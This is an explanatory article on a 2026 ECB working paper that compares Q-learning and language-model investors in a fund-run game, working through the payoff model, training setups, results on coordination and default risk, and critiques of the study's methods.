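# The 2026 ECB working paper on AI investors and fund runs: Q-learning and language models compared

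## The study and the fund redemption game behind it

A run on an investment fund happens when many investors take their money out at once, partly because each fears that the others will. Economists have usually modelled runs with human investors in mind. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues replaced the humans in one such model with two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Q-learning investors are simple programs that learn by trial and error what each choice tends to pay. LLM investors are copies of a large language model that read a description of the situation and reason about what to do. When the fund could default, the Q-learning investors pulled their money out even where staying paid more on average, whatever the others did. The LLM investors avoided that mistake. But where theory allows either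 a full run or no run, copies of the same language model disagreed after reading the same text, which produced a partial run that was hard to predict.

The authors conclude that the type of AI matters for financial stability in its own right, alongside the state of the economy. The strength of that conclusion depends a good deal on the game the AI investors played, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

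### Publication and authors

Kartik Anand (Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank), Sophia Kazinnik (Stanford University), Agnese Leonello (ECB) and Ettore Panetti (University of Naples Federico II) wrote the paper. The ECB published it, but according to a disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and not those of the ECB, the Bundesbank or the Eurosystem (the ECB together with the national central banks of the euro area).

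Anand and colleagues' first draft, dated 30 June 2025, had "Financial Fragility" in its subtitle where later versions have "Financial Stability". The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, issued the discussion paper in September 2025, already with the final version's abstract. The ECB published the working paper on 6 May 2026 and a short article for a wider audience in its Research Bulletin on 21 May, according to its *Sophia Kazinnik* page. The game hardly changed between versions. The draft's "equity fund" and "bond fund" became a fund without default risk and a fund with it, and Anand and colleagues switched to a different language model.

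The ECB's Research Bulletin article *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) opens with the observation that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of equity trading volume in the United States and other major markets. This opening is slightly misleading because the AI investors in the study do not trade. They hold shares in a fund and decide once per round whether to redeem or keep them. Nobody buys anything, there is no market price to move, and speed gives no advantage because everyone decides at the same moment. The study is therefore evidence about AI that decides whether to leave a fund, and hardly any evidence about flash crashes. According to the article, the same logic covers bank runs, attacks on currencies and runs on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value), since in all of these people's fears about one another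 can do the damage.

### Why a run can be rational

Diamond and Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that a bank run can happen even when every depositor acts sensibly. Their bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and puts the money into long-term projects that it can end early only at a loss. On an ordinary day, only the people who need cash withdraw it, and everyone gets paid. But if a depositor expects all the others to withdraw today, it makes sense to get there before them, because the bank will have to sell its assets for less than they would eventually have been worth and will run out of money before it has paid everyone. Both a run and calm can therefore come about because depositors expect them.

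Economists would say this bank has two equilibria, which are situations where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The bank, its loans and its depositors are the same in both, and only the expectations differ. This makes runs hard to predict, because you can know everything about a bank's books and still not know whether there will be a run tomorrow. Diamond and Dybvig also showed that government deposit insurance can help prevent runs, because depositors who will get their money back in any case have no reason to join the queue.

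A mutual fund, which pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds, has no such insurance. At first sight it does not need any, because it does not promise investors a fixed sum. The value of a share in the fund depends on what the fund's assets are worth that day, so a loss affects all investors alike and no one should gain by leaving first.

Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, based their theory on the timing of fund redemptions. An investor who redeems gets the value of the share at that day's close, but the fund mostly raises the cash afterwards by selling assets. If those assets are hard to sell, the fund has to accept less than they are worth, and the investors who stayed bear the loss. Someone who expects many others to redeem therefore has a reason to redeem as well, even if they think the fund's investments are good. The three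 economists also tested the idea on data from real funds.

This property is called strategic complementarity. Redeeming becomes more attractive to each investor as others redeem, so redemptions encourage further redemptions. Many situations work the opposite way. When most drivers take the motorway, for example, the back road becomes the better choice, and drivers who switch to it ease the congestion.

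### The game

Anand and colleagues use a simplified version of the Chen, Goldstein and Jiang model. There are 50 investors (N), each with one share. Of these, 30 (A) are active, and the other 20 always stay. Each active investor chooses either to redeem and receive 1 immediately (R₁) or to stay and receive an uncertain amount later.

The later amount depends first on the fundamental, θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments. Whatever is still in the fund is multiplied by R × θ, where R is 2. At θ = 0.5 the fund returns the same amount of money, and at θ = 1 it returns double. In the simplest version of the game, everyone knows θ before choosing.

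An investor's payoff from staying in the fund also depends on how many others redeem. Illiquidity, λ, is the extra amount of assets the fund must sell per unit of cash it raises, which the paper sets at 0.25. To pay one investor 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. If ten investors redeem, they receive 10 and the fund shrinks by 12.5.

With W for the number of other investors who redeem, an investor who stays receives:

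R₁ × R × θ × (N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W)

The numerator is what is left in the fund after the sales, and the denominator is the number of remaining shares. The fraction can also be written as 1 − λW/(N − W). Each redemption raises the total selling cost, λW, and leaves fewer investors, N − W, to share it.

When θ = 0.6, R × θ is 1.2, which is what staying pays if nobody else redeems. If ten others redeem, 37.5 remains for 40 shares and staying pays 1.125. If 20 others redeem, 25 remains for 30 shares and staying pays 1, the same as redeeming. If all 29 other active investors redeem, 13.75 remains for 21 shares and staying pays 0.79. The first ten redemptions reduce the payoff from staying by 0.075, the next ten by 0.125, and the last nine by 0.21. The table adds a weaker and a stronger fund for comparison.

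| Others who redeem | Staying pays, θ = 0.45 | Staying pays, θ = 0.6 | Staying pays, θ = 0.8 | Redeeming pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.125 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1 |

The last column never changes because the fund can always pay redeeming investors in full. Even if all 30 active investors redeem, it needs to sell only 37.5 of its 50. The model ensures this by assuming that there are at most N/(1 + λ) active investors, which is 40 here. Unlike depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's bank, investors who redeem don't have to queue and can't arrive too late to be paid. Only the investors who stay face any uncertainty.

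### Two bounds and the range between them

When θ is low enough, redeeming is best for an investor whatever the others do. This is true in the table's θ = 0.45 column, where every value is below 1. The cutoff comes from the case most favourable to staying, in which nobody else redeems. Staying then pays R₁ × R × θ, which is less than R₁ whenever θ is below 1/R. With R = 2 the cutoff is 0.5, which the authors call the efficient redemption bound. The cutoff does not depend on illiquidity, because the fund sells nothing in this case.

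Anand and colleagues justify calling the 0.5 benchmark "efficient" with the case of a perfectly liquid fund (λ = 0), where redeeming below 0.5 simply gets money out of a losing investment. When selling is costly, the benchmark is no longer quite right for the fund as a whole. Raising 1 in cash means giving up assets worth 1.25, which would have returned 2.5 × θ, or more than 1 if θ exceeds 0.4. At θ = 0.45, all 50 investors together end up with 45 if everyone stays but only 41.25 if the active ones leave. The active investors still gain by leaving, at the expense of the 20 who never move. The 0.5 benchmark therefore somewhat understates the waste when everybody's money is counted.

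The upper cutoff comes from the opposite case, the one least favourable to staying, in which all 29 other active investors redeem. If staying pays more than 1 even then, it is best whatever the others do. Setting the payoff formula equal to R₁ with W = A − 1 and solving for θ gives:

θ = (1/R) × (N − (A − 1)) / (N − (A − 1)(1 + λ)) = 0.5 × 21/13.75 ≈ 0.76

This is the no-redemption bound, which the paper gives as 0.77. (The fraction is printed upside down in the appendix proof, which would put the upper bound at 0.33, below the lower one.) Unlike the lower bound, it rises a lot with illiquidity. At λ = 0.05, the most liquid fund in the study, it is about 0.54, barely above the lower bound. At λ = 0.35 it is about 0.97, so nearly every fund worth staying in is also vulnerable to a run.

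In the intermediate range between the bounds, the payoffs alone do not determine whether investors stay or redeem. At θ = 0.6, redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 1.2 if all the others stay, so you stay, but only 0.79 if they all redeem, so you redeem too. "All stay" and "all redeem" are therefore both equilibria, just as in the bank. The run leaves everyone worse off, since each active investor gets 1 instead of 1.2, and the 20 passive investors, who have no say, get 0.75 instead of 1.2. Yet no single investor could do better by staying while the others redeem.

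Within this range, the fundamental determines how many others an investor must expect to redeem before redeeming becomes the better choice. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 14 of the 29 others leave. The threshold rises to 20 at θ = 0.6 and 27 at θ = 0.7. Runs may become less likely as θ rises, but the theory so far doesn't imply this, because "all redeem" remains an equilibrium up to the upper bound.

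The paper considers only pure strategies, in which each investor definitely redeems or definitely stays. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each active investor redeems with some probability. At θ = 0.6, if that probability were about 68%, each investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying, and the group would split. This equilibrium is unstable, because if investors expected slightly more redemptions, they would all want to redeem. Still, its existence means that a split group does not by itself prove that any investor reasoned badly.

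### Why default risk should make no difference

In the first version of the game, the fund pays a known return of R × θ. In the second version, it can default. The investments pay off at the full rate R with probability θ, and with probability 1 − θ the investors who stayed get nothing. The fundamental θ now represents both the strength of the investments and the probability that they pay out.

At θ = 0.6, with nobody redeeming, staying used to pay 1.2 for certain. Now it pays 2 with 60% probability and 0 with 40% probability, which still averages 1.2. If ten others redeem, staying pays either 1.875 or 0, which averages 1.125, as before. The same holds at every θ and for any number of redemptions, so every entry in the table is still correct as an average.

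The model's investors are risk-neutral, so they care only about the average payoff. For them the two versions are the same game, with the same bounds and the same equilibria. This equivalence depends on risk neutrality, since many people could reasonably prefer a certain 1 to a gamble with a 40% chance of losing everything. If a group of AI investors redeems more once default is possible, average payoffs cannot be the reason, so the explanation must lie in how those investors handle risk or how they learn.

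### The four predictions

Anand and colleagues draw four predictions from the model and hold the AI investors to them:

1. When everyone knows the fundamental, all active investors redeem below the efficient redemption bound and none redeem above the no-redemption bound. In the intermediate range, either outcome can occur.
2. Default risk does not change how many investors redeem.
3. When investors do not know the fundamental, and each has only a private signal (their own slightly wrong reading of it), all still redeem below the lower bound and none above the upper one. In between, the share who redeem never rises as the fundamental improves, because each investor leaves only if their signal falls below a common threshold.
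4. Fragility rises with illiquidity.

The three predictions differ in how much they rule out. The second is the strictest, since any systematic gap between the two versions of the fund counts against it. The first is strict outside the intermediate range, but inside it allows either a full run or no run at all. Even there, it rules out half the investors leaving while the other half stay, at least under the paper's restriction to pure strategies. The third removes this ambiguity because private signals leave only one equilibrium, so the theory predicts a particular number of redemptions at each θ.

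Fragility, the study's measure of harm in the fourth prediction, is the average share of investors who redeem when the fundamental is above the efficient redemption bound, where they would all have done better if everyone had stayed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik described a system as stable if investors don't run unless they have a good reason to. The prediction follows because costlier sales raise the threshold at which investors redeem, while the efficient redemption bound stays at 0.5.

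The payoff formula also gives a rough scale for reading the fragility measure. If everyone knows θ, λ is 0.25, and there is a full run at every point of the intermediate range, fragility would be about 0.53. If investors always stayed in the fund throughout that range, it would be 0. Anything higher than 0.53 would mean that investors were leaving funds when staying was the better choice no matter what the others did, which fear of a run could not explain. The measure does not capture how predictable redemptions are. A fund that loses half its active investors every time gets the same score as one that loses all of them half the time, although the two cases pose different problems for a fund manager who has to keep cash ready.

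## How the two kinds of AI investor were built

A Q-learning investor starts with no information about the payoffs from redeeming or staying, and learns them by playing the fund game half a million times. An LLM investor is given the rules, including the payoff formula, and decides once. Anand and colleagues say in slides presenting the study that they chose these two types to contrast how AI investors learn with how they reason.

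### The Q-learning investor's table

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its later choices to earn more. The Q stands for quality, meaning how good an action is in a given situation.

Each of the 30 active investors has its own table with 75 rows and two columns. Each row is a state, a situation the program can distinguish, defined here as a narrow band of the fundamental. The columns are the two actions, redeem and stay. Each cell holds a Q-value, the investor's current estimate of what that action pays in that state. These 150 values are everything the investor has learned about the fund.

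One play of the game is an episode. The simulation draws a fundamental, and each investor finds the matching row and picks an action. Usually it takes the action with the higher Q-value, but sometimes it explores, choosing between the two at random with equal odds. It then receives its payoff and updates a single cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest payoff gets in each new estimate. Anand and colleagues use 0.1, so each new estimate is 90% the old estimate and 10% the latest payoff.

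Take a fund without default risk at θ = 0.6, and suppose an investor's estimate for staying starts at 1. It stays three times in this state:

1. Nobody else redeems, so staying pays 1.2. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02.
2. Ten others redeem, so staying pays 1.125. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 1.02 + 0.1 × 1.125 = 1.0305.
3. All 29 others redeem, so staying pays 0.79. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 1.0305 + 0.1 × 0.79 = 1.006.

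Redeeming always pays 1 in this version, so the estimate for staying is still slightly higher. One more full run would lower that estimate to 0.98, and the investor would start redeeming in this state. The 0.98 would stay in the table, because each update changes only the cell for the action taken. If staying became a good choice again, the investor would discover this only by exploring.

The rule also bases the estimate mostly on recent payoffs. The latest payoff has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on, so the last 22 payoffs account for about 90% of the estimate. If payoffs vary at random from one episode to the next, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 19 of them. Half a million episodes therefore teach the investor much less than one might expect, because each new payoff reduces the weight of the earlier ones.

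### What the investor leaves out

The textbook Q-learning update also adds to the reward a discounted estimate of what the program can earn from the next state onwards. A program learning a maze, for example, can then give credit to a step that brings it closer to the exit. Anand and colleagues' version omits this term and doesn't need it, because each episode is a new game with a newly drawn fundamental. Each Q-value therefore estimates only an average payoff. The paper describes the investors as maximising their cumulative reward, but what an investor does in one episode affects the game it faces in the next only through what the other investors learn from it. The investors also keep no record of who redeemed last time, so they cannot learn to punish or reward one another.

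The other 29 investors do not appear in the table. The program treats them as part of its environment and receives only its own payoff as feedback. As Anand and colleagues point out in their draft, this means that a Q-learning investor cannot distinguish a low payoff caused by bad luck from one caused by other investors' redemptions. The environment also keeps changing, because all 30 investors are learning at once. In the first episodes nearly all of them choose at random, so an investor that stays can expect about 14 or 15 others to redeem. Later, the others mostly follow their own tables, which changes the average payoff that each investor is estimating.

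The program also does not apply what it learns in one row to any other. A thousand good experiences of staying at θ = 0.80 do not change the estimate for θ = 0.85, and the program does not represent the fact that a higher fundamental is better. Many reinforcement learning systems avoid this problem by replacing the table with a neural network, so that experience in one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. Anand and colleagues use the table version because it is simple and economists can interpret it, and they take it to represent the reinforcement learning already common in algorithmic trading. The results may not apply to systems that use neural networks.

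### How much the Q-learning investors explore

Each training round lasts 500,000 episodes. The probability that an investor explores in episode t is 0.99999 to the power t, so it starts close to 100% and then falls steadily:

| Episode | Probability of choosing at random |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 500,000 | 0.7% |

An investor makes about 100,000 random choices over a whole round, a fifth of its total. About 87% of these come in the first 200,000 episodes. Fewer than 1,200 come in the last 100,000 episodes, which leaves at most a few dozen for each value of the fundamental, and only half of those are choices to stay. An investor with a wrong estimate late in training therefore has few opportunities to correct it.

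The authors justify the decline in the exploration rate by saying that exploration is a form of training, which costs money, and that a declining rate is standard in this literature. In the draft the rate fell faster, leaving each investor with only about 71,000 random choices. This assumption, like the learning rate, has a large effect once the fund can default.

Anand and colleagues ran 25 separate training rounds, with the investors learning from scratch each time, and averaged the results. That comes to 375 million decisions for each version of the game. They report that the results are qualitatively the same if training continues until the share of investors redeeming stabilizes. According to the draft, the results also held with a million episodes and a larger fund in which 70 of 100 investors were active.

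### The LLM investors

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns learned from a huge amount of text. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought to work through the problem before giving an answer. For the published version, Anand and colleagues used a reasoning model called R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The baseline prompt is short. It describes the model as one of the fund's active investors, with the goal of maximising its return. It gives the payoffs from redeeming and staying, using the same formula as the theory, and briefly explains each symbol. It includes every value except W, the number of other active investors who redeem, which the model has to judge. It also states that the passive investors never redeem. The answer must be one word, "redeem" or "stay".

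The authors introduce default risk by changing one line of the prompt, which now gives θ as the probability that the fund pays out. The model therefore gets the exact chance of default by reading the prompt. The prompt does not include instructions on how to weigh risk against return.

The prompt also leaves out most information about the other investors, including their goals, whether they can see the same fundamental, and the fact that they are copies of the same model reading the same words. The theory's first prediction assumes that everyone knows θ and knows that everyone else knows it too. The prompt does not state this, though a sensible reader would probably assume it. Telling the model that the other investors are copies of itself could also matter a lot, because that would be a good reason to predict that they will decide as it does. The authors tried other wordings of the prompt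 in the version without default risk, but none included this information.

Each investor is a separate call to the model, so a fund at one value of the fundamental θ takes 30 calls. Anand and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the model picks the most likely next word each time. Small numerical differences between calls can still lead to different answers, so the researchers ran everything three times. With 25 values of θ, that makes 2,250 decisions for one version of the fund.

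Each call to the language model is independent and includes no record of earlier decisions or payoffs. The draft included some LLM investors with limited memory, whose prompts reported redemptions and payoffs from the previous round, but the published experiments are all one-shot.

### Why the authors wanted readable reasoning

The draft used two OpenAI models, 4o-mini and o3-mini. Anand and colleagues say they chose R1 because anyone can download it, which makes the experiment easier to repeat, and, more importantly for the study, because its full chain of thought is available to researchers, unlike those of other reasoning models.

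Each set of 30 decisions therefore comes with 30 written explanations. The authors had a separate language model read each explanation and identify the belief about other investors that settled the decision, and the reason for that belief. The model then sorted the beliefs and reasons into a few standard categories from game theory. The authors prefer this to asking the investors about their beliefs afterwards, because a model might then make up a justification for its earlier choice.

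The prompt for the second model includes the investor's final decision, which could bias it towards finding a belief that fits. The method also assumes that the written reasoning produced the answer, but a model's chain of thought can leave out things that influenced it. The categories are therefore good evidence of how the investors argued, but somewhat weaker evidence of why they decided as they did.

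### Is the comparison like for like?

Both types of investor play the same game, with the same 25 values of the fundamental θ, evenly spaced from 0.4 to 1. Both can also solve the easiest version, in which a fund has a single active investor and no default risk. When Anand and colleagues tested this version, the Q-learning investor and the LLM investor both correctly switched from redeeming to staying at around θ = 0.5.

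What the investors know, and how they come to know it, is very different.

| | Q-learning investor | LLM investor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | None | The payoff formula, and whatever it picked up in training |
| Chance of default | Felt only through payoffs | Stated in the prompt |
| Practice | 500,000 episodes | None |
| Feedback | Its own payoff each time | None |
| Experience of the other investors | Trains alongside them | None |

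The ECB article says the two types worked in the same environment with the same goals, and concludes that AI architecture is itself a source of instability. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, Kazinnik called this a new form of model risk, where a system behaves badly "not because of bad inputs, but because of the AI design itself". But the inputs also differed, because the language-model investors were given a formula while the Q-learning investors received a stream of payoffs.

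This affects both of the study's main contrasts. The LLM investors can account for default risk with one multiplication because they are given the probability and the payoff, while the Q-learning investors have to estimate the same average from a series of wins and losses. When the Q-learning investors coordinate better, they have already had half a million episodes together, whereas the LLM investors are more like 30 strangers guessing what the others will do at their first meeting. People would probably also coordinate better with practice.

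Anand and colleagues could reply that these differences are part of what they mean by architecture. A footnote in the working paper defines it broadly, including how a system represents information and the role of its prior knowledge. By that definition the claim is correct, but it doesn't identify which part of the architecture is responsible. The two types also need not work with different information. A researcher could start the Q-learning investors with the correct average payoffs in their tables, or give the LLM investors a list of past payoffs and no formula. The paper does neither. The LLM investors with memory in the draft come closest to the second, but they still had the formula.

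As a rough calculation for the first case, suppose the fund can default, θ is 0.8, and an investor starts with the correct estimate for staying when nobody else redeems, which is 1.6. Each default pays 0 and cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row would bring it down to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming pays. The chance of any particular five episodes all ending in default is about 1 in 3,000, but the investor faces each value of the fundamental thousands of times, so such a streak is likely eventually. Correct information at the start would not protect the investor for long, because the update rule would overwrite it.

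The difference isn't only about information, and it may not be about reinforcement learning in general. A learner that saw the same payoffs but weighted them all equally would come very close to the true average after a few thousand tries, at least if the other investors stayed in the fund. The usual argument against equal weights is that old payoffs become misleading when the environment changes, as it does here because the other investors are learning. But the draft also reports that a single Q-learning investor, with no other active investors, redeems too often once the fund can default, so a fixed learning rate and fading exploration are enough to cause the problem.

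I therefore read the default-risk result as a comparison between one way of learning from payoffs and a system that did not have to learn the payoffs.

Neither type of investor would find these conditions in a real fund. No fund has a history of half a million redemption decisions to learn from, so a Q-learning investor would have to train in a simulator, and whoever wrote the simulator would have to choose the payoff rule. An LLM investor would have no exact formula to read, so it would have to estimate the chance of default and the cost of other people's redemptions from news, prices and fund reports, all of which can be wrong.

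## First experiment: a fund that cannot default

When Anand and colleagues tested each kind of investor on its own, both switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, the efficient redemption bound. Q-learning can therefore find the better action from payoffs alone when the payoffs don't change, and the language model can work it out from the formula. If either kind chooses badly among 30 investors in this version of the fund, the presence of the others must be the cause. Q-learning is slow, though. In the draft, Anand and colleagues report that a lone Q-learning investor's behavior stabilized after about 250,000 episodes, half of its training.

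### Thirty investors who know the fundamental

With all 30 active investors in the game, the Q-learning and language-model investors both did what the theory predicts wherever it makes a single prediction. All of them redeemed below 0.5 and stayed in the fund above the no-redemption bound of about 0.76.

In the intermediate range, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when the fundamental was below a reported switching point of 0.558 and all stayed in the fund when it was above, in one training round after another. LLM investors facing the same fundamental made different choices, with some redeeming and others staying, though fewer redeemed as the fundamental rose.

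The theory allows either a full run or no run at every point of the range, so the Q-learning investors' behavior is consistent with it. But it can't explain why they settled on not running at θ = 0.65 every time. The outcome was also fairly good for them. Of the 20 tested fundamentals above 0.5, they ran at only two, 0.525 and 0.55, so fragility was about 0.1. It would have been about 0.5 if they had run throughout the range.

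The LLM investors' split contradicts the first prediction, at least if each investor has to choose one action for certain. The mixed equilibrium, in which everyone redeems with some probability, doesn't explain the split either, because the LLM investors redeemed less as the fund got stronger and the equilibrium predicts the opposite. A stronger fund takes more redemptions to make an investor indifferent, so the equilibrium probability of redeeming rises with the fundamental, from about 45% at θ = 0.55 to 68% at 0.6 and 92% at 0.7.

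### Why the Q-learning investors switch at 0.558

According to Anand and colleagues, each Q-learning investor behaves as if the other 29 were tossing coins. Suppose every other active investor redeems with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. Usually between 10 and 19 of them will redeem. Averaged over all the possible numbers, the fraction in the payoff formula, 1 − λW/(N − W), comes to 0.896. An investor who stays can therefore expect 2 × θ × 0.896, which equals 1 when

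θ = 1 / (2 × 0.896) = 0.558

Early in training, the other investors do choose at random, with equal odds of staying and redeeming, because the exploration rate starts near 100%. Staying then pays 0.985 on average at θ = 0.55, slightly less than redeeming, and 1.03 at θ = 0.575. The number of redemptions varies between episodes, but an investor's running estimate is typically within 0.01 of the true average. By the time exploration fades, most of the tables give redeeming the higher value at 0.55 and staying the higher value at 0.575.

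The difference then reinforces itself. At 0.55, the payoff from staying falls towards 0.72 as the other investors stop exploring and redeem, while at 0.575 it rises towards 1.15 as they stay.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) describes the same drift in the stag hunt, a two-player game. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other chases the stag and 2 if both choose hares, and a hunter who chases the stag alone gets nothing. "Both stag" and "both hare" are equilibria, and "both stag" is better for both hunters. But against a partner who chooses at random, the average payoff is 2 for the stag and 2.5 for the hare. A learner in early training therefore tends to choose the hare, which lowers its partner's average payoff from the stag, and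 the pair ends up with 2 each.

In the fund, the same mechanism mostly leads to the good outcome. When λ is 0.25, investors who choose by coin toss do only moderate damage, so staying is the better response to them over nearly four fifths of the intermediate range.

Anand and colleagues compare this behaviour to level-K reasoning, a model of people who think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players. The comparison fits the switching point, but a Q-learning investor doesn't model the other players. By the end of training, the values in its table also don't reflect play against level-0 players. At θ = 0.6, the entry for staying should be close to 1.2, the payoff when everyone stays, rather than the 1.07 expected against level-0 players.

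### How well the coin-toss threshold fits

The authors also call the outcome the risk-dominant equilibrium. The term has a clear meaning for two players. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) defines the risk-dominant action as the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt above, that action is to hunt the hare.

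With 30 players the definition becomes ambiguous, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the draft, because there are several ways to be evenly unsure about 29 people. Each of them might toss a separate coin, which is the version the authors use. A single toss might decide for all of them, so that they either all redeem or all stay. Or every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 might be equally likely, which is the belief behind the threshold in global-games theory, where investors have slightly different private signals. The payoff formula gives a different switching point for each assumption:

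| Assumption about the other 29 investors | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a separate coin | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Every number of redemptions is equally likely | 0.572 | 0.589 | 0.607 |
| One toss decides for all | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

The Q-learning investors' behaviour is consistent with any switching point between 0.55 and 0.575, because the tested fundamentals are 0.025 apart. Anand and colleagues write that 0.5581 "perfectly aligns" with that behaviour, but 0.572 would fit equally well. The experiment does rule out 0.604, which would have meant runs at both 0.575 and 0.6.

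Testing a slightly less liquid fund would distinguish between the first two thresholds. At λ = 0.30, the tested value 0.575 falls between them, so coin-toss investors would stay and investors at the global-games threshold would redeem. At λ = 0.35, the value 0.6 also falls between them. The study already uses values of λ up to 0.35 elsewhere, so the test would take little extra work.

The draft used fundamentals 0.01 apart, close enough to separate the two thresholds even at λ = 0.25. But according to its appendix, the cutoffs in its figures were calculated for a fund with 70 active investors out of 100 and values of λ no higher than 0.2, so the comparison there is not clean.

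The best argument so far for the coin-toss account is the training schedule, because the programs start by choosing at random. For the same reason, the result may not hold for learning programs that start differently or treat risk differently. In the stag hunt experiments of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse learners settled on hunting the hare and earned about 20 as a team, while less risk-averse ones learned to hunt the stag and earned about 60.

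Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such variety. They proved that, for a smooth variant of Q-learning, a period of exploration can leave the learners much better off in some games and much worse off in others, with no upper limit on the gain or loss. They also stress that the outcome depends on the whole path of the exploration rate, not just its final value. Q-learning investors with a different exploration schedule could have a different switching point in the same fund.

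### What the LLM investors assumed about each other

Anand and colleagues report that the LLM investors, in their written reasoning, correctly identified how many others must redeem at each fundamental before redeeming becomes the better choice. They disagreed about whether that many would redeem.

The authors used the second language model, which read the written reasoning, to identify what each investor assumed. They instructed it to find the passage in which the investor committed to a belief about the others, because they assumed that an investor may explore several scenarios but settles on one. The model then received the extracts for all 30 investors together and sorted them into categories.

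At θ = 0.55, it sorted the justifications into four groups:

- Payoff comparison: the investor compares what each equilibrium pays.
- Strategic uncertainty: the investor notes that it has no information about the others and gives both actions equal odds.
- Worst-case avoidance: the investor picks the action with the highest guaranteed payoff.
- Equilibrium analysis: the investor uses a formal concept, such as how much it would lose by departing from each equilibrium.

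These led to four kinds of belief. Two of them involve a focal point, an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. The table compares the payoff from staying under each belief with the payoff of 1 from redeeming.

| Belief | Assumption about the others | Staying pays, θ = 0.55 | Staying pays, θ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point (efficient) | All stay | 1.10 | 1.30 |
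| Uniform prior | Each equally likely to redeem or stay | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Focal point (safe) | All redeem | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| No belief | None, so the worst case decides | 0.72 | 0.85 |

At θ = 0.55, staying is worthwhile only for investors who expect the efficient outcome. Those investors stayed and all the others redeemed, so each made a sensible choice given its belief.

Investors' beliefs changed with the fundamental, θ. Below 0.5, nearly every investor was labelled "no belief", because redeeming is best there whatever the others do, so investors don't need to guess. The same label dominated above the no-redemption bound. In between, beliefs were mixed, and the share of investors expecting everyone to stay grew as θ rose, which makes sense because a stronger fund can survive more redemptions before staying becomes a mistake. The ECB paper treats both patterns as confirmation that beliefs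 drive the redemptions.

The authors attribute the poor coordination partly to investors with pessimistic beliefs and partly to those with no particular expectation. The second explanation can hold only near the bottom of the range. As the table shows, an investor who thinks the others are as likely to redeem as to stay should redeem at 0.55 but stay at 0.65, as an optimist would. Even in the most cautious case, where the investor assumes a 50% chance that all the others redeem and a 50% chance that they all stay, the switch from redeeming to staying comes at 0.604. If the LLM investors calculated correctly, redemptions above that point must have come from those who expected a run or looked only at the worst case.

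### How far to trust the categories

The categories look tidier than they would if they had come from the texts alone. The sorting prompt required three or four kinds of justification and listed four, and the four "identified" at θ = 0.55 are the ones on that list. It also listed five kinds of belief, and all were used except the belief that the other investors play the mixed equilibrium. A reader with a different list might have divided the same 30 explanations differently.

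Some of the labels are also imprecise. "No belief" covers both an investor at θ = 0.9 who doesn't need to guess and an investor at θ = 0.6 who refuses to, though only the second is cautious. The list describes the safe focal point as the risk-dominant equilibrium in which all redeem. By the paper's own coin-toss measure, "all redeem" is risk-dominant only below θ = 0.558, so the description is wrong for most of the intermediate range.

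A more serious problem is the possible bias from showing the second model each investor's final decision. Suppose an investor's reasoning wavers between optimism and fear, and the investor then decides to redeem. A reader who knows the decision will naturally classify the reasoning as fearful. The close match between beliefs and decisions therefore comes partly from the method. The authors could easily check this by hiding the decision and asking the second model to predict it from the reasoning, or by having people code a sample of the explanations. They report neither check.

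### Why identical prompts gave different answers

For each value of the fundamental, all 30 LLM investors were the same model given the same prompt at temperature zero, so in principle they should all have produced the same text.

In practice, the scores that the model gives to possible next words can differ slightly from one call to the next, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations can change. These differences matter only when two words are nearly tied. The model can then choose a different word, and because each later word depends on the earlier ones, that one change can lead to a different line of reasoning.

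Anand and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a finding. They think the model is on the boundary between several valid ways of approaching the problem, and the prompt gives it no basis for choosing among them. The results at the extremes support this. The same rounding must occur at θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.9, yet all 30 investors agree at each value. Rounding therefore produces disagreement about the decision only where the arguments on each side are closely balanced.

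It's less clear how much randomness was present. The paper does not name the service that ran the model or report how often two calls produced the same reasoning word for word. It also gives no results for other temperatures, so we can't tell whether the split would widen with ordinary settings or was already at its widest.

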